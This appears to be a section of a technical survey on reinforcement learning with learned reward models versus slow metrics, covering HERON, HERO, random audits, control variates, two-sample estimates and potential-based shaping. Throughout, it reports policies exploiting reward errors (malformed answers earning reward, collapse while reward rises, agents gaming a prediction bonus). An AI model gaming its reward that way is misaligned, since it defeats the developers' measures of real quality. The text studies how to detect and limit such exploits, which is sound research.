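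*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes HERON, which trains a reward model on preferences derived from several programmatic signals. For traffic lights, these signals include queue length and waiting time. A person ranks the signals by importance, and a program compares two attempts on the most important one. If the attempts differ by less than one standard deviation on that signal, the program compares them on the next.

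For simple control tasks, the researchers retrained the reward model every 400 steps. For traffic lights, they increased the gap between updates as 100 × 1.3^t steps. If t is the number of updates so far, the gaps are 100, 130, 169 and so on, and a run of 9,000 steps has 12 updates instead of 90 with a fixed gap of 100.

The reward model's accuracy dropped sharply at step 1,000, when its comparisons began to come from a trained policy instead of one acting at random. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining is necessary. Training with HERON took about 25% longer than training on a hand-weighted sum of the signals.

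Using the metric at widening intervals suits a policy that changes most at the start of training. But exploitation can begin hundreds of steps into a run and then spread within 100 steps, as Wang, Hao and colleagues found with their planted flaws. It is safer to run the metric on a small sample of new outputs at short intervals, and to retrain the reward model whenever the average size of R − M rises well above its value on validation data.

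The results don't settle whether a learned reward was needed. On traffic lights, HERON beat a policy trained directly on the standard reward formula, even when both were scored by that formula. On four simulated robots, it matched the formula-trained policy on two and fell short on two. On Half-Cheetah, for example, HERON scored 0.62 and the formula-trained policy scored 0.94. HERON was given only the ranking of the signals, not their weights in the formula, so imitation error may not explain the whole shortfall.

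### Validity checks, stopping and audits

Some safeguards still use the learned model to score ordinary outputs. One is a validity check, a small program that runs before scoring and gives a fixed low reward to anything malformed, as CodeScaler's syntax gate does for code that doesn't parse. A similar check on the form of an answer would have stopped the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments from earning rewards with a single brace. These checks take almost no compute, but they only stop exploits that someone has anticipated.

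The developer should also decide when to stop training by the metric's score, not the predicted score, and keep the saved version of the policy with the highest M on held-out outputs. With 500 outputs and a pass rate of 60%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a fall of two points between versions may be chance. Using the same prompts for every version usually reduces this noise. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate, so the chosen version needs a final test on fresh prompts.

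Random audits look for exploits that an average might hide. If an exploit makes up a share q of the policy's outputs, a random sample of n outputs misses it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049, so the audit misses the exploit about 5% of the time. Keeping that miss rate requires roughly 3/q outputs, which is 3,000 for an exploit that appears in 0.1% of outputs. An audit of 300 would miss that exploit 74% of the time. Regular audits are more likely to catch it, because an exploit that R rewards becomes more common as training continues.

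Scoring the outputs with the highest values of R is a quicker way to find exploits. If 100 exploits among 10,000 outputs all rank near the top on R, the top 300 outputs will contain nearly all of them. But that sample doesn't show what the average output is like, and it omits good outputs that R underrates, so a random audit is still needed. Both audits catch only errors that the auditor can recognise, so if the metric M is the auditor, an output that M also overrates will pass.

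### Combining the two scores

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the metric more authority. Their method, HERO, uses a rule that checks a mathematics answer against the reference, together with AceMath, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. The rule divides them into those that pass and those that fail, and HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately within each group. With u running from 0 for the lowest score in a group to 1 for the highest, the reward is

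- −α + 2αu if the answer fails
- 1 − β + 2βu if the answer passes

When the training problems were easy for the rule to check, α and β were both 0.05, so failing answers had rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing answers had rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. For problems that were hard to check, and for a mixture of the two kinds, α and β were both 0.1. The reward model can't raise a failing answer's reward above a passing answer's as long as α + β is less than 1.

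The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter policy. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 48.2 on benchmarks that a rule can check easily and 47.1 on those where GPT-4o had to judge the answers.

| Training problems | Benchmarks | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
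| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, and its averages were also the highest for a second policy. The reward model's scores on all four easy benchmarks are the same after training on hard problems as after training on the mixture, so one set of scores may be a copying error.

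How the reward combines the two scores matters more than simply including both. A plain weighted average scored 58.7 on the easy benchmarks at its best weight, hardly more than the rule alone. Replacing AceMath with a 72-billion-parameter version made little difference to HERO.

Training with the reward model alone collapsed on problems that are hard to check. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero at step 150, while the average reward rose past 40. The figures in the table probably come from versions saved before such a collapse. Training with the same reward model stayed stable on problems that are easy to check.

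HERO limits the reward model less than the narrow ranges suggest, because GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose α and β are 0.05 and four of a group's eight answers pass. The difference between passing and failing then changes an answer's weight in the update by about 2, while the learned score changes it by at most 0.2. If all eight fail, the learned score alone determines the weights, which run from −1.53 to 1.53 when the scores are evenly spread. Making α ten times smaller wouldn't change those weights. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves this for a bonus added to the reward. When every attempt fails and the bonus accounts for most of the variation, normalisation cancels the bonus's coefficient.

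Letting the reward model distinguish between answers within each group seems to have helped in HERO's case. Accuracy on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard benchmarks, was 62.2% when the model made no such distinctions, 65.2% when it made them only among passing answers, 68.4% when it made them only among failing answers, and 73.2% when it made them within both groups. Some of the failing answers may have been correct, since the best rule the researchers tested recognised only 68.4% of correct answers to hard problems. A reward model that ranks those answers first corrects the metric a little, but if it ranks them by style, it reintroduces the imitation gap in the groups where the rule offers no guidance.

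HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and this raised HardVerify-Math accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2%. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel a weight shared by all the answers to a prompt, so the weight has an effect only if it is applied after normalising.

### Using the learned model to reduce noise

With a technique called a control variate, training can use a learned model without letting the model's errors change what the policy learns on average. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a related quantity from each sample and adds back the related quantity's average. This leaves the expected result unchanged, and it makes the estimate less noisy if the two quantities vary together closely enough.

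With M as the reward, the policy gradient is the average of M(y) ∇log π(y). Subtracting the same expression for R and adding it back gives

∇J = E[(M(y) − R(y)) ∇log π(y)] + E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

The R terms cancel for any R, so even a bad reward model doesn't bias the gradient. The last term equals ∇E[R(y)], the slope of the average learned score. The rearrangement helps only if that slope can be calculated more accurately than from the same few samples.

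Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, do this with backpropagation. If the output is a smooth function of the policy's weights and some random noise, y = T(θ, ε), the estimate from one sample is

(M(y) − R(y)) ∇log π(y) + ∇θ R(T(θ, ε))

MetricGAN's update resembles only the last term, so errors in its reward model can distort the update. The other term uses the metric's own score to correct those errors.

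For example, the earlier one-parameter policy writes a passing program with probability 0.2. Suppose R gives passing programs 0.9 and failing ones 0.1. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.8 for a pass and −0.2 for a failure.

| Output | Probability | Contribution with M alone | Contribution of M − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Fails | 0.8 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.160 | 0.032 |

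The average score from the learned model R has a slope of 0.128. Adding the average correction of 0.032 gives 0.16, the correct gradient. If the slope is known exactly, the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate falls from 0.32 to 0.024. If R is completely wrong and gives failures 0.9 and passes 0.1, the correction averages 0.288 and the slope is −0.128, so the total is still 0.16.

Grathwohl and colleagues train R to minimise the variance of the gradient estimate rather than the squared difference between R and M. Their version for discrete outputs, RELAX, replaces each discrete choice with a continuous approximation and corrects for the difference. Their experiments with discrete choices used small models, and the method would probably be hard to apply to a language model that makes thousands of choices in a row.

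PPO and GRPO already use a simpler control variate called a baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* describes both: this 2026 paper explains that PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the policy's average reward on a prompt, while GRPO uses the average of the sampled group. A baseline b(x) that depends only on the prompt contributes nothing on average, because

Σ π(y) b(x) ∇log π(y) = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

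So a developer can train a network to predict the metric's score and use it as a critic without giving the policy a new objective to exploit. A baseline that varies with the answer biases the gradient unless the developer applies the correction described above.

These methods still run the metric M on every output in the correction term, so they save metric calls only if the less noisy gradient lets training finish in fewer steps.

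### Estimating the metric from a few calls

When the metric is slow, a developer can run it on a few outputs and the network on many:

estimate of average M = (average of R on N outputs) + (average of M − R on n other outputs)

The result is unbiased because the second average corrects for R's average error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses this idea to build confidence intervals from a small set of reliable labels and a large set of predictions. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the estimator to survey sampling in the 1970s.

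Suppose M and R each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of M − R is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. With 100 metric calls and 10,000 separate predictions, the variance of the estimate is

1/10,000 + 0.2/100 = 0.0021

The 100 metric calls alone would give a variance of 1/100 = 0.01, and matching the combined estimate's variance of 0.0021 would take about 476 calls. If a metric call takes 10 seconds and a prediction takes 0.1 seconds, the combined estimate takes about 2,010 seconds of computing, while the 476 calls take about 4,760.

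At a correlation of 0.4, however, the variance would be 0.0121, which is worse than ignoring the network. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies R by a weight λ in both averages and remains unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ here is about 0.40, which lowers the variance to 0.0084. As a rule of thumb, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimates the fraction of labels saved as roughly the squared correlation, or 81% for a correlation of 0.9. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 labelled outputs.

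The correlation has to hold for the current policy's outputs. If it falls because the policy has begun to exploit R, the estimate becomes noisier but stays unbiased, meaning it is still correct on average over repeated samples. But if an exploit appears in 0.1% of outputs, 100 metric calls will miss it 90% of the time, and each of those estimates will tend to be slightly too high.

The same idea turns random audits into a training reward. The developer runs M on each output with probability p and sets the reward to

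- R + (M − R)/p if M ran
- R if it did not

For any output, the average of this reward is M. The earlier exploit scores 2 under R and 0 under M. With p = 0.1, its reward is 2 nine times in ten and 2 − 2/0.1 = −18 once in ten, which averages to 0. The policy therefore gains nothing on average from R's error, and the metric runs on only a tenth of the outputs. However, the reward is noisy, with a standard deviation of 6 for this exploit. Clipping the rewards or dividing them by the group's standard deviation would also remove the guarantee that they average M, so this reward suits a plain policy gradient better than standard GRPO.

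### Rewards for partial outputs

A metric that scores only finished work gives no guidance along the way. A learned model can provide some by estimating how promising a partial output is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such guidance without changing which policy is best. Let Φ(s) be a potential, meaning any score for the current state s. When the policy moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

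γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Bonuses of other kinds can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, covers an agent that learned to go round in circles because its bonus rewarded progress without charging for moving away.

When the bonuses are differences in potential, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Suppose γ is 1 and a network estimates a program's chance of passing its tests as 0.3 at the start, 0.6 halfway and 0.9 just before the end. The bonuses are +0.3, +0.3 and, when the program ends and its potential drops to zero, −0.9. They add up to −0.3, the negative of the starting potential, whatever the policy wrote in between, so a pass is still worth exactly 1 more than a failure.

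The final drop to zero is essential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a potential left over at the end biases the total, because no later step subtracts it. Without the drop, the failing program in the example would keep both bonuses, 0.6 points in all, and a policy could earn more by exploiting the network.

The potential must also depend on the state, not the policy. It need not be accurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a developer can keep improving the network. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that common practices such as reward normalisation preserve the guarantee only under certain conditions.

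Wang's experiments show that a bonus of similar form can fail badly outside those conditions. Wang gave language-model agents a bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The total bonus could never exceed 0.1, while success at the task earned 10. But the bonus depended on the policy's own predictions, and GRPO divided the rewards of individual steps by their standard deviation. All eleven runs that kept this set-up collapsed. On simulated household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Reducing the bonus tenfold made no difference, but removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to its level without a bonus.

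Shaping is useful only if training assigns rewards to intermediate steps. If the algorithm gives each finished answer a single score, the shaping bonuses add up to a constant for each prompt, which acts only as another baseline. Theorem proving is one natural case for rewarding intermediate steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a potential that rises with each valid step and collapses at the first error, though it presents this as a guide and not a guarantee.

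### Costs and remaining gaps

| Method | Main cost | What the metric must provide | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the reward model | Metric calls and network training throughout the run | Scores for the policy's new outputs | Metric gap, and the imitation gap between updates |
| Validity checks | Very little | Rules that run on any output | Both gaps among valid outputs |
| Stopping by the metric | Metric calls for every saved version | Scores for held-out outputs | Metric gap, and the imitation gap up to the stopping point |
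| Random audits | About 3/q metric calls for an exploit with share q | Scores for a random sample | Metric gap, and the imitation gap on rarer exploits |
| HERO | Both scorers on every output | Pass/fail verdicts with few false positives | Metric gap, and the imitation gap among answers with the same verdict |
| Control variate | The metric on every sampled output, plus the network | Scores during training, but no derivatives | Metric gap |
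| Two-sample estimate | A few metric calls and many predictions | Scores for a random sample | Metric gap, plus noise from rare errors |
| Potential-based shaping | Predictions for partial outputs | A score for the finished output | Metric gap, if the conditions hold |

### Better optimisation of a flawed metric

None of these methods is designed to close the metric gap, and the ones that work best on the imitation gap can make the metric gap's consequences worse. Suppose again that an exploit makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs. This time the flaw is in the metric, which scores the exploit 2 although its true worth is 0. Ordinary outputs are worth 1 and score 1. A fixed reward model happens not to have learned the flaw and scores every output 1. The table shows the optimal policy at β = 0.1.

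| Reward | Share of exploits | Average M | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model that missed the flaw | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward model retrained until it matches M | 95.7% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

The retrained model imitates the metric better by every measure, but the policy trained with it is nearly worthless. The fixed model did no harm here only because its error happened to cancel the metric's. This is no reason to prefer a poor imitation, because another fixed model might reward something that people don't value and the metric doesn't reward.

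MetricGAN+ may contain a mild case of this problem. The replay buffer that raised PESQ from 2.82 to 3.05 lowered CBAK, which predicts how listeners would rate the background noise, from 3.38 to 3.15. CBAK includes PESQ, so its other components must have worsened enough to outweigh the gain in PESQ. Fu and colleagues suggest that MetricGAN+ scores below rival systems on CBAK because its design always leaves a little noise in the recording. That seems equally true with and without the buffer, so it doesn't explain the fall. The two other composite scores rose, and nobody ran a listening test on these versions.

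The listening tests elsewhere gave mixed results. In the 2026 test, experts preferred the version of SEMamba trained without its continually retrained PESQ predictor, but people's ratings confirmed much of the improvement from retraining ProxIQA. A plausible explanation is that the ProxIQA compressor still had real faults that VMAF could detect, while SEMamba was already good enough that much of the remaining PESQ gain had little to do with how speech sounds.

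Closing the imitation gap also removes a warning sign. With a fixed reward model, M eventually falls while R keeps rising, so the developer knows to stop. If R follows M closely, both can rise until the end of the run, and a rule that stops training at the metric's peak never triggers. The developer then needs evidence of U at regular intervals, such as blind comparisons between saved versions. About 200 independent comparisons will detect a 60–40 preference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

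If people prefer an earlier version, the developer can stop there, raise the KL penalty or repair the metric. Repairing the metric makes any stored scores out of date, so the developer has to rescore the replay buffer before retraining R, or R will keep learning the old flaw.
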